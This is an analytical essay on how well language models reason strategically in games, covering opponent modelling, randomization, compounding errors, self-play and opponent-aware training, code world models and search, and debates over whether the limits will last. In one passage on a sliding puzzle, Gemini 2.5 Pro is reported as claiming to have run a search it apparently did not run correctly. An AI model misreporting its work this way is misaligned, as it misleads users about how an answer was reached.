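In October 2025, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested evaluation and choice by giving models the belief about their opponent. They told eight models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how many steps ahead the opponent thinks, then checked whether each model chose the best response. In their invented game, the model picks one of six rows (A to F) in a table of numbers, the opponent picks one of six columns (K to P), and both receive the number where the row and column meet. The model's best row depends on how many steps ahead the opponent thinks.

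| Opponent's steps of reasoning | Row the opponent expects | Column it chooses | Model's best row | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | At random | C | 63.7 on average |
| 1 | Any, at random | K | B | 77 |
| 2 | C | N | D | 82 |
| 3 | B | O | E | 85 |
| 4 | D | P | F | 94 |
| 5 | E | M | A | 96 |

An opponent who expects the model to pick at random chooses K, the column with the highest average payoff, so the model should choose B. An opponent who thinks one step further expects the model to choose C, the best row against random play, and so chooses N, which makes D the model's best response. The right row is different for each opponent, so a model can't do well by always picking the same one.

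Most models chose the best response even when the opponent thought many steps ahead, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Scores were lower in a beauty contest with awkward numbers, where players choose from 1,250 to 8,761 and aim for 90 percent of the average. The researchers attribute this to arithmetic errors, because scores often improved when they accepted answers within 10 percent of the right one instead of 5. But each further step of reasoning in this game lowers the answer by exactly 10 percent, so the wider margin also accepts a player who reasons one step too far. Some of the errors within that margin may therefore be strategic.

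When the models could choose how many steps ahead to reason against people, they typically stopped after three or four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking reasoned more steps than its final answer used in 37 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 21 percent. In some of the published examples, Claude settled on a shallower answer because it expected most people to think only a step or two ahead. In the ordinary beauty contest, o3 reasoned about two steps ahead against people but chose the equilibrium against experts or copies of itself. A shallow answer can therefore reflect a reasonable belief about the opponent.

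### Rules of thumb

The models relied more on rules of thumb in the money request game, where thinking further ahead never leads to a single answer. Some found the equilibrium mix of requests from 15 to 20, then picked one number, often at the end of a range. In one run, o3-mini chose 15 because it was the lowest number in the mix. Other models chose a prominent number, such as 11, 19 or 20, without working out the equilibrium. A setting that makes a model's text more random didn't meaningfully change this.

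Choosing 15 does no harm against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, since every request in the mix earns 20 on average. But an opponent who notices the habit can ask for 14 and collect 34. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe such rules as new and distinct from known human biases. That claim seems too strong for a preference for the ends of a range, because people also favour options that stand out.

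Both the 2025 study and the one by Sobotka and colleagues show that prominent features of the options, such as a letter or the end of a range, can affect a model's choice. The studies conflict on whether models act well on a belief they are given. Most models in the 2025 study did, but those tested by Sobotka and colleagues didn't consistently earn more when the prompt stated their beliefs.

The most likely explanation is a difference in written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues made their open models answer with a single letter or a short line, while several models in the 2025 study reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, which fits this explanation, but they are also stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

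### Errors that build up

Even a player who rarely makes a mistake at any one step will make many over a long game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in general game playing fell this way over successive moves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task. Larger models correctly completed many more turns, even when smaller models were nearly perfect on a single turn. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone didn't fix this problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

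The tasks had no opponent, so this weakness isn't specific to strategy. It could still do more damage in a strategic game, where a rival can exploit a mistake before the model corrects it.

### Opponents who react

Counting past moves is enough against an opponent with fixed habits, but not against one that tries to predict the player. *Beyond Successful Play* tested models against the second kind of opponent in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, where each side chooses one of two places. The opponent is a program that estimates where the model will go and chooses its move based on that estimate. The program calculates the estimate explicitly, so the researchers know exactly what it is at each moment.

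When GPT-5.4 was asked what the opponent believed in recorded games, its answers were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent, with an average squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. In another test, GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate, with the recorded game unchanged. It then chose the better action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. Its choices were worse with beliefs shuffled between decisions than with its own estimates, so the content of the belief mattered.

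GPT-5.4 could also do the necessary calculations. When the prompt gave the opponent's exact rules, the model worked out the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. However, it had trouble inferring the opponent's belief from the moves alone. A short history may not contain all of that information, but a small model trained on this task made better forecasts from the same observations.

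Withholding information had a similar effect on Qwen2.5 7B after the researchers trained it to predict these opponents. Its average squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 when the prompt no longer stated the opponent's type and settings.

GPT-5.4 was weak at forming the belief, whereas Llama formed a good belief and didn't act on it. Much of this difference probably comes from the opponents, since Llama's had fixed habits that it could learn by counting. GPT-5.4 also reasoned before answering. The GPT-5.4 result comes from only 54 decisions in six matches of one simple game, but it agrees with GENSTRAT, in which GPT-5.4 exploited an opponent almost fully once it could read the opponent's strategy.

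### How widely each cause applies

| Cause | Specific to strategy? | Worse on unfamiliar tasks? | Found in 2026 commercial models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor beliefs when several inferences must be combined | No | Not tested | In GPT-5.4 mini, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written reasoning |
| Beliefs that change too little in later rounds | No | Not tested | Yes, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Actions that don't follow from beliefs | No | Unclear, though worse with a third action | In GPT-5.4 mini |
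| Failure to randomize | Mostly | Found in both familiar and invented games | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Errors that build up over many steps | No | Yes, in models from 2025 | Not in a controlled test |
| Poor inference about opponents who adapt | Yes | Not tested | In GPT-5.4 |

The entry on accumulating errors relies on Świechowski and colleagues, who found that renaming the terms in a game's rules reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy more after ten moves than after one. There is little evidence that unfamiliarity worsens the other causes. The models Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested did better in the invented payoff table than in the famous beauty contest, where the arithmetic was harder. When Sobotka and colleagues retold their two-action games as decisions by a company's chief executive, the smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's habits, but there was no consistent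 decline overall.

These causes explain models' poor play in certain games better than they explain the performance gap between routine and non-formulaic tasks. To explain the gap, researchers would need to track a model's beliefs and actions throughout a familiar game and an equally difficult unfamiliar one. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

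## What narrows the gap?

Making a model play better doesn't narrow the gap if its scores on familiar and new games rise by the same amount. Few studies measure both scores, and many test on games that were left out of the training run but have long been described in textbooks. It is more useful to compare how far each improvement carries over to games unlike those used in training.

### Larger and newer models

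Sinha and colleagues found that larger models make fewer slips over many steps, and newer models have usually had more training on checkable rewards. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent between March and September 2026. A model that already played a familiar game well could not have improved that much on it, so the gap has probably narrowed by this measure, although ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests opponent modelling.

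The benefit is uneven. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B from 2024 and the larger Qwen3 14B from 2025 on seven classical multiplayer games. Before any extra training, Qwen scored 82.7 and Llama 12.9 in a game labelled "Battle". In the diner's dilemma, where people splitting a bill choose cheap or expensive dishes, Qwen scored 13.1 and Llama 69.6.

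More thinking has had mixed effects too. It cut GPT-5's losses in scattered chess positions. There was weak evidence that it helped in GENSTRAT, and it made no measurable difference on conceptual arguments.

### Learning to consider the other player's reaction

Most reinforcement learning adjusts a model as if the other player's behaviour were fixed. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price in pounds of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each makes 4 units, the price is £4 and each earns £16. Neither can gain by changing its output alone, so a learner that treats its rival as fixed stops there. But if one firm makes 5 units, its rival's best reply is to cut back to 3.5. The price is then £3.50, and the larger firm earns £17.50.

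Foresight Optimization, which Wang and colleagues introduced in April 2026, adds this kind of reaction to a standard training method called PPO. For each response, PPO divides its probability under the current model by its probability under an earlier version. It multiplies this ratio by the response's advantage, meaning how much better than expected things turned out, and adjusts the model to increase the product within set limits. Foresight Optimization adds a correction, roughly:

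new model = old model + PPO's adjustment + η × (sensitivity × influence)

Influence is how much a change in the player's behaviour would alter what the other player learns to do. Sensitivity is how much the player's result depends on the other player's behaviour. η (eta) sets the weight of the correction. In the example with the firms, each extra unit one firm produces makes its rival cut about half a unit, and each unit the rival cuts is worth about £4 to the firm, so expanding is initially worth £2 per unit.

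One model plays both sides, and the correction applies only during training. Afterwards, the model generates text as usual, without calculating how the other player will react.

Wang and colleagues trained the models on two word games. In one, a speaker names features of an object until a listener can identify it, and the reward is higher when this takes fewer turns. In the other, Taboo, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word first. OpenAI's o3 did well as defender but poorly as attacker, where it had to anticipate the other player. The models learned first by imitating example conversations, then by reinforcement learning. The table gives their average scores on the seven classical games, which were not part of their training.

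| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation of both word games | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation, then Foresight Optimization | 60.1 | 64.3 |

The paper reports an average of 51.5 for the untrained Qwen, but the seven scores it lists average 57.7. The reported figure makes the improvement look twice as large as it was. It also makes one decline look like a gain, because imitation training on two guessing games that don't require anticipating another player lowered Qwen's average from 57.7 to about 55.

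Foresight Optimization beat PPO by 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen. These are modest gains from five runs per game, and the tables give no margins of error. Llama's auction score also fell from 28.9 to 13.3 over the course of training. The gain carries over to games the models weren't trained on, but those games are standard examples in game theory, so this isn't evidence of better play in unfamiliar ones.

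### Self-play on other games

In self-play, a model's opponent improves along with it. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation. They subtracted the average reward for each game and seat from every reward, so if the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as 0.6 instead of 1. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning.

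The researchers then tested the models against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Snake, Pig Dice and Truth and Deception had not been part of the training.

| Model | Three trained games, average wins (%) | Snake (%) | Pig Dice (%) | Truth and Deception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 18.2 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| After self-play | 47.1 | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 49.1 | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |

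The large rise after self-play started from a low base. The starting model had done worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and poker, probably because it often failed to produce a usable move. A better comparison is the instruction-tuned model, which developers had trained in the usual way to follow requests. The self-play model scored 2 to 9 points higher than that model in games left out of self-play training and slightly lower in the games used for it. Ordinary training therefore seems able to teach much of what self-play taught.

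The choice of opponent affected the result. A model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate against that opponent from 0 to 62.5 percent, but improved less on other tests than the self-play model. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent. Training against random moves made the model collapse. *Stratagem* (2026) raises a related concern that self-play may teach a model rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside one card game.

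A wider range of games might prevent this. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games, then trained other models on these and the three from *SPIRAL*. With hundreds of game variants, each one comes up too rarely for a reliable running average of its results. *GameSmith* therefore estimates the expected result by combining the results of other plays of the same variant with a prediction from the variant's features. For example, if four other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3.

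*GameSmith* mainly measures transfer on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, so it provides little evidence about strategy. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 23 families of games instead of 4, with the same total number of recorded games, raised its average score from 59.1 to 63.5. Adding recordings of the same games stopped helping after about 1,000. For Mistral Nemo, however, training on ordinary reasoning problems worked better (53.7) than training on games (47.9).

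*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on simple arcade games such as Snake improved at Atari games it had not practised. Atari games are also well known, so this result has the same limitation as the Foresight Optimization result.

### Turning rules into code

A model can also write a program that simulates a game, then let a search algorithm choose the moves. The program, called a code world model, needs functions that set up the starting position, list the legal moves, apply a move, detect the end of the game and return the payoffs. For games with hidden cards, it also needs a function that generates hands consistent with what the player has seen.

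In a common counting game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The textbook method is to leave a multiple of four. Suppose the rules change so that players may take one, three or four. With five counters left, a player who follows the textbook method takes one, and the opponent takes the remaining four and wins.

A search algorithm instead calls the functions for each legal move, then for each reply, until the game ends.

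| Move | Counters left | Opponent's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 | 4 | Take 4 | Loss |
| Take 3 | 2 | Take 1, the only legal move | Win |
| Take 4 | 1 | Take 1 | Loss |

The search finds the winning move, which is to take three, without using a general method for the game. The language model only has to supply a correct list of legal moves.

Most games have too many continuations to list. Monte Carlo tree search samples them instead, often choosing the next move to examine by the highest value of

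average result so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant, often about 1.41. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has averaged 0.6 over 60 tries and another 0.5 over 10. Their values are 0.99 and 1.46, so the search tries the less explored move next. With hidden cards, the search also samples what the opponent might hold. A player with the king in three-card poker faces a queen or a jack, and the search pools the results for both, because the player can't tell which it is.

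*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used tree search to help a model write and repair such programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games with opponents and hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules and five recorded games, wrote a program, and corrected it whenever it failed to reproduce the recordings. A search algorithm then used the program to play against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches of each.

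| Game | Invented for the study? | Wins for code and search | Losses | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized chess | Yes | 200 | 0 | 189 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | Yes | 182 | 17 | 0 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 166 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 68 | 118 | 16 |

Players did not receive a list of legal moves, and they forfeited if they made an illegal move or failed to give a valid one in time. All the wins in backgammon and nearly all those in generalized chess came from forfeits, so they show that code can follow rules reliably, not that it plays better strategy. Generalized tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence, because code and search won most of those matches through play. The benefit also appears in Connect Four, a familiar game. In Hand of War,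 the code-based player lost more often than it won, and 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits.

The model had little trouble with unfamiliar rules when it wrote code. Its programs for generalized chess and generalized tic-tac-toe reproduced every test move. It struggled far more with gin rummy, an old card game with intricate scoring. The gin rummy program still failed about a quarter of the tests after 500 repair attempts. It beat Gemini anyway because Gemini forfeited nearly every match. Writing code may therefore reduce the part of the gap that comes from new rules but leave complicated rules as a problem.

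### Code that passes its tests and still loses

A program can also reproduce every recorded game and still be wrong about a rule that seldom comes up. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, left one tiebreak rule out of the description of a small board game. The rule decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without it could pass every test and agree with the true game in at least 98 percent of the positions visited during search. A search using that program scored 40.4 percent against an equally strong search with the correct rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both used the correct rules.

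The chance that a rule never comes up in N random games is (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that it comes up in one game. For this rule, the result is 88 percent for five recorded games and 8 percent for 100. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm by multiplying this chance by how much not knowing the rule worsens play.

The GPT-5 models he tested wrote correct code for the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one, even when given more examples of it in use. This limits the method when nobody states the full rules. Lehrach and colleagues supplied the rules as well as the recordings, so their results don't show whether a model could have worked out the rules from play alone.

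Testing a program on positions that good players reach is more effective than testing it on positions from random games. In Beacon, a small hidden-information game designed by Aguilar Martín, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks but lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault.

### Having a model invent the search algorithm

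Lehrach and colleagues used existing search algorithms. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash try to invent better ones. The model proposes changes to a search program, the system tests each version by playing games, and the model then builds on the most successful versions.

A mediocre search can look good if it has excellent advice about a particular game. The researchers therefore develop two parts separately. One is the general search procedure, which is the same for every game. The other is knowledge of a single game, such as which moves look promising. They score a new procedure by comparing it with PUCT, an established search method, using the same knowledge for both:

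score = (new result − PUCT's result) / (best possible result − PUCT's result)

If PUCT averages 0.2 points, the new procedure averages 0.6, and the maximum is 1, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. This scoring puts easy and hard games on the same scale.

They then tested the procedures from five separate runs against 15 established ones, with 50 milliseconds per decision. The table shows the share of games in which the new procedure ranked above PUCT.

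| Games | Number | New procedure ranked higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the procedures | 50 | 65.2 |
| Designed by people and held out | 19 | 62.2 |
| Generated by program | 360 | 70.4 |
| Played with trained neural networks as advisers | 17 | 52.9 |

The advantage was about as large on the held-out and generated games as on the ones used in development, which is good evidence that it extends to unfamiliar games. With neural networks as advisers, the new procedure was not clearly better than PUCT, because the margin of error included 50 percent. The opponents were other search algorithms, so these figures don't show how the new procedures would do against people or language models.

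Better search can't make up for poor judgement of positions. Dedicated game programs were much stronger than the new system and won nearly every match at medium difficulty. Even against their easiest settings, the new system scored at most 10 percent in 9-by-9 Go and 7 percent in chess, though 32 to 41 percent in Othello.

One attempt at opponent modelling made play easier to exploit. The researchers measured exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win from a player's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, the new search with evolved advice about moves and positions had an exploitability of 0.91. Adding a function that guessed the hidden cards from the opponent's actions raised it to 1.21. In Liar's Dice, exploitability rose from 0.47 to 0.57. An opponent can deceive a player who reads too much into bets. The function might still help against ordinary opponents, because exploitability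 measures only the worst case.

### Solvers and memory

For poker, a model can use a solver, a program that approximates an equilibrium. Many solvers simulate repeated play and track regret, meaning how much more each action would have earned than the one chosen. They then play each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. If calling has a regret of 6, raising 2 and folding none, the solver next calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these strategies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

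A language model with a solver has to describe the cards, the pot and the possible bets correctly, and then follow the solver's answer. Foster's experiment suggests that this last step can fail, because Gemma 4 seldom used the random-number generator it had. A solver covers only the game it was built for. A newly invented game has to be coded correctly first, and may still be too large to solve, as 23 of GENSTRAT's 50 games were. An equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to weak players, so the language model still has to model its opponents.

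Tree search over code has had some success in poker without a ready-made solver. In Leduc poker, Lehrach and colleagues' system broke even against Gemini 2.5 Pro in one seat and won 1.55 chips a match in the other, though the results varied widely.

Memory can help a model keep what it has already worked out. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its earlier reasoning, whereas the agents that Guo and colleagues tested had notes but hardly improved. This may be partly because Astra's memory contained facts about the game it was playing, while the other agents' notes contained general advice that they had to apply to new positions.

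### Training without a checkable answer

These methods don't apply directly when no program can decide whether an answer is good. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and have another model grade each attempt against it. The grade is then the reward in training. They can also train a model to predict expert ratings, such as those Cooper and colleagues collected, and use its predictions as the reward.

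KellyBench offers some indirect support for rubrics, since Claude Opus 4.6 produced a better strategy when given the experts' checklist. But the checklist was in the prompt for that one task, so the result doesn't show whether training with rubrics would carry over to other tasks. A rubric that grades only the written plan would also reward a model for including the Kelly formula, even if the model never used the formula. Training on expert ratings could reward style over substance.

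Graded rewards can also make training unstable. Wang and colleagues tried GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average. It worked on Taboo, where a player wins, loses or ties, but often collapsed on the object-naming game, where faster success earns a higher reward. The researchers suspect that GRPO penalized successful but slow conversations. For example, if four conversations score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.6, the average is 0.84, so the fifth is penalized even though the listener found the object. A rubric also produces graded scores, so it could cause the same problem.

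### When it matters where the gain comes from

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus its harness, the software around it. Training changes the model, while adding a solver or stored notes changes only the harness. Code world models depend on both, because the model has to write good code and the search chooses the moves.

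Software alone can let a smaller model outperform a larger one. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. They had Flash write code that blocked illegal moves in 145 text games. With this code, Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 one-player games, Flash wrote a program to choose every move, and the program earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

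Someone who only wants good moves in a game with complete rules has little reason to care whether the model or the software finds them. But it matters to a manager who asks a chatbot how to respond to a rival's price cut. No one has written a simulator for that market, and the chatbot may not build one unless asked, so the manager benefits mainly from improvements in the model. A simulator would also need assumptions about how the rival will react, and if those were wrong, a search could rate a bad plan highly and recommend it.

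## Are there good reasons to expect the limit to last?

A chatbot that now gives a manager poor advice about a rival's price cut may give good advice next year. A list of current models' mistakes can't rule this out, because such lists keep getting shorter as new models come out. Anyone who expects the weakness to last needs a reason why more training and better software won't remove it. Critics have looked for such a reason in how models generate text, the feedback they train on, and their inability to keep what they learn.

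### How earlier examples of failure have aged

In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* collected tasks that language models handled badly. One was blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges coloured blocks into a target pattern. Models did poorly at it, and almost always failed once testers disguised the puzzle with other words. The disguised wording was itself hard to read, since in one version an object could "feast" another object. According to an update added to the post within months, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the original and disguised puzzles.

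The post also cited a test of scheduling and trip planning, but a commenter found many errors in it. One task asked for 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip. That adds up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each of the two travel days counts toward both the city left and the city reached. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been due to faults in the test.

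In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala asked several models to find the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle. Six pieces sit on a three-by-three board with three empty squares, and a piece can move only into an empty square directly beside, above or below it.

| Piece | Start | Target | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Top left | Centre | 2 |
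| Leaf | Top middle | Bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | Middle left | Bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | Centre | Top left | 2 |
| Star | Middle right | Top middle | 2 |
| Flower | Bottom middle | Top right | 3 |

No solution can take fewer than 15 moves, the sum of the last column. This one takes exactly 15: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up. GPT-4.5 gave 30 as the minimum. Every legal move changes the total distance to the targets by exactly one, so a solution must take an odd number of moves and none can take 30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear. But when Sotala began by asking it how to solve such puzzles in general, it chose a suitable algorithm, wrote the code and found the 15-move answer.

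Commenters soon reran the puzzle. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini-high solved it, at least two of them by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have run a search and answered 23. Sotala's post also describes o1 repeatedly losing at tic-tac-toe to the same fork, a move that creates two threats at once. After GPT-5 came out, a commenter found that it blocked the fork when using extended reasoning but still lost to it otherwise. Nobody seems to have published results of the same tests on the leading models of 2026.

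Sotala wrote in advance that success on these tasks wouldn't change his mind, because developers could easily train models on them. That is reasonable for a puzzle anyone can look up, but it means only fresh problems can test his claim. ARC-AGI-3's private games are closer to fresh problems, and scores on them rose steeply in 2026. After talking to commenters, Sotala also became much less confident that longer reasoning wouldn't solve the problem.

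Another popular example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Apple's finding that reasoning models failed at this and other classic puzzles, and presents it as evidence that they can't reason reliably beyond their training data. But a tower of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. A model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would finish ten discs without an error only 36 percent of the time. Failures on tall towers may come from such errors and not from unfamiliarity.

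### Common patterns and rare ideas

*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the *Strategy Science* special issue, argues that the way language models work puts a lasting limit on them. Training teaches a model frequent patterns best, so the model gives rare continuations very low probabilities. The software that picks each token often drops the least likely candidates. The article argues that breakthroughs come from rare ideas that contradict what nearly everyone has written. It concludes that language models as currently designed "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

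There is good evidence that older models favoured frequent patterns. In tests from 2023, they could shift every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is a common puzzle code, but failed to shift them by 2 or 8. The article's newer evidence is weaker. It puts the best models about 20 to 30 percent behind people on tests of explanation and deduction, but the 2025 models it names include GPT-4.2 and Gemini 2.0 Ultra, which OpenAI and Google don't appear to have released.

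The inference from rare words to rare ideas is also doubtful, because a model that drops unlikely tokens can still reach unlikely conclusions. Suppose a model writes an argument of 200 steps and at each step picks a continuation that had a 90 percent chance. The chance of that exact argument was 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. In the altered rock-paper-scissors, for example, a solver writes down three averages and then solves for the mix. Both steps are standard, but they lead to an answer that differs from the one in most textbooks. Training on checkable rewards weakens the link further, because it makes successful text more likely even if it was rare in pretraining.

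According to the article, models are brittle on novel proofs and probably don't construct genuinely new ones, so new mathematics is a good test of its argument. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth knew of no existing solution that the model could have memorized. One problem doesn't show how often models can do this, but it is evidence that they aren't limited to answers people have already written down.

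A defender of the article has two replies. Solving an open problem usually adds to accepted mathematics, whereas the article's strongest claim is about ideas that overturn several accepted beliefs at once. Good ideas are also much easier to recognize in mathematics than in business. Suppose a model produces a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and a program can check each attempt. In 3,000 attempts, the model has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the program can then identify. A company with 3,000 product ideas can launch only a few, and may wait years for the results.

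The article also argues that a user who tells a model to reject an accepted belief has to know which belief is wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can try many possibilities and discard the failures. Models' success in mathematics therefore undermines the claim that they can't produce unusual ideas, but not the claim that they can't pick out a good strategy.

The article's main business example is the 2007 iPhone. Apple left out the keyboard, stylus and 3G, sealed the battery, chose a glass screen and put a near-desktop operating system on a phone. Each choice went against industry opinion, and the article argues that a model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested something like an improved BlackBerry. That may be true, but it is a thought experiment. Most people in the industry also missed the idea, and Apple built a prototype with a keyboard in case typing on glass failed.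 The example shows that such ideas are rare, but not that people can have them and models can't. The article acknowledges that no benchmark measures truly novel strategy, so its strongest conclusion rests on its account of how models work, not on a direct test.

### Feedback that comes late or never

Thane Ruthenis made the argument about feedback in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 forum post on why he didn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. He predicted that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He expected it to produce tools that work reliably on fixed tasks but fail on others. In his picture, a model does well only on scattered tasks and on tasks very similar to them. Answers to many strategic questions are hard to check, so if he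 is right, models could keep improving at mathematics and code while staying poor at strategy.

Ruthenis wrote that his other predictions might no longer hold if models solved mathematics. He mostly expected them to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared its hardest part saturated only in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. It is unclear whether this counts as solving mathematics, because Ruthenis didn't define the phrase and doubted that checking conjectures faster would lead to major new theories.

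In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, though he still gave about a 20 percent chance to scenarios in which they transform or destroy the world.

The evidence on whether skills carry over is mixed. Reasoning modes made no measurable difference in Cooper and colleagues' tests, which fits Ruthenis's view. But newer models mostly judged the same arguments better than older ones, so models improved at a task with no accessible right answer. Larger models or better training text could explain this improvement just as well as reinforcement learning. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence against Ruthenis than they look, because a program can score those games and developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

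Another reply is that many strategic judgements become easier to check with time. A memo that recommends entering a market usually includes predictions about sales or rivals' actions, which a reader can compare with events six months later. Developers could collect such outcomes from their users and train on them.

Luck makes it hard to judge strategists by their results. Suppose a good strategist makes the right call 60 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent of the time. The poor strategist still has a 38 percent chance of getting at least six of ten decisions right, but only a 3 percent chance of getting at least 60 of 100 right. Few executives make 100 comparable decisions, but developers of a model that advises thousands of firms could collect that many results within months. Even then, they would see only how the chosen option turned out, not how the rejected ones would have.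 And results can't settle some questions, such as which of several equilibria is fairest.

Progress on hard-to-check tasks may also be difficult to see. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduced a 2018 experiment. In the 2018 experiment, a judge sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both use tree search to plan their choices. The researcher scored three attempts by each model against 14 requirements.

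Almost no attempt reproduced the experiment until GPT-5, after which most did. But models had been meeting more and more of the requirements since GPT-3.5, which a test of whether the code worked would miss. o1 was the first model to build a proper search, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 got most of the code right but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the liar act as a partner.

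Improvement on individual requirements can produce such a jump. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent per requirement, it meets all of them 49 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 87 percent.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 this task would have looked impossible to train on, because all the attempts were so bad that a grader couldn't have told which were better. The same may be true of some strategic tasks today. But the researcher knew what a correct solution looked like when writing the 14 requirements, and the original paper had been public for years. Nobody can write an equally reliable list for a strategy that no firm has tried. The experiment shows that progress can stay hidden, but it is not evidence that this is happening in strategy.

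### Meeting each situation afresh

A person who negotiates with the same supplier for years learns how that supplier thinks. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless software saves it. Some commenters on Sotala's post consider this the main obstacle to more general AI. They argue that people become competent in new situations by learning over a long period, and that what a model picks up within one conversation doesn't replace that. If they are right, a model faces each new market or opponent with little more than it knew when its training ended.

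Another commenter replied that no breakthrough is necessary, because developers can add stored notes, lengthen the context (the text a model can take into account at once) and retrain models from time to time. The commenter also pointed out that people, too, often fail to recognize a puzzle they have learned to solve when its names are changed.

A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days to read that. This is plenty for a single negotiation but very little compared with a career in one industry. So over longer periods, a model would depend on notes and have to judge what was worth writing down.

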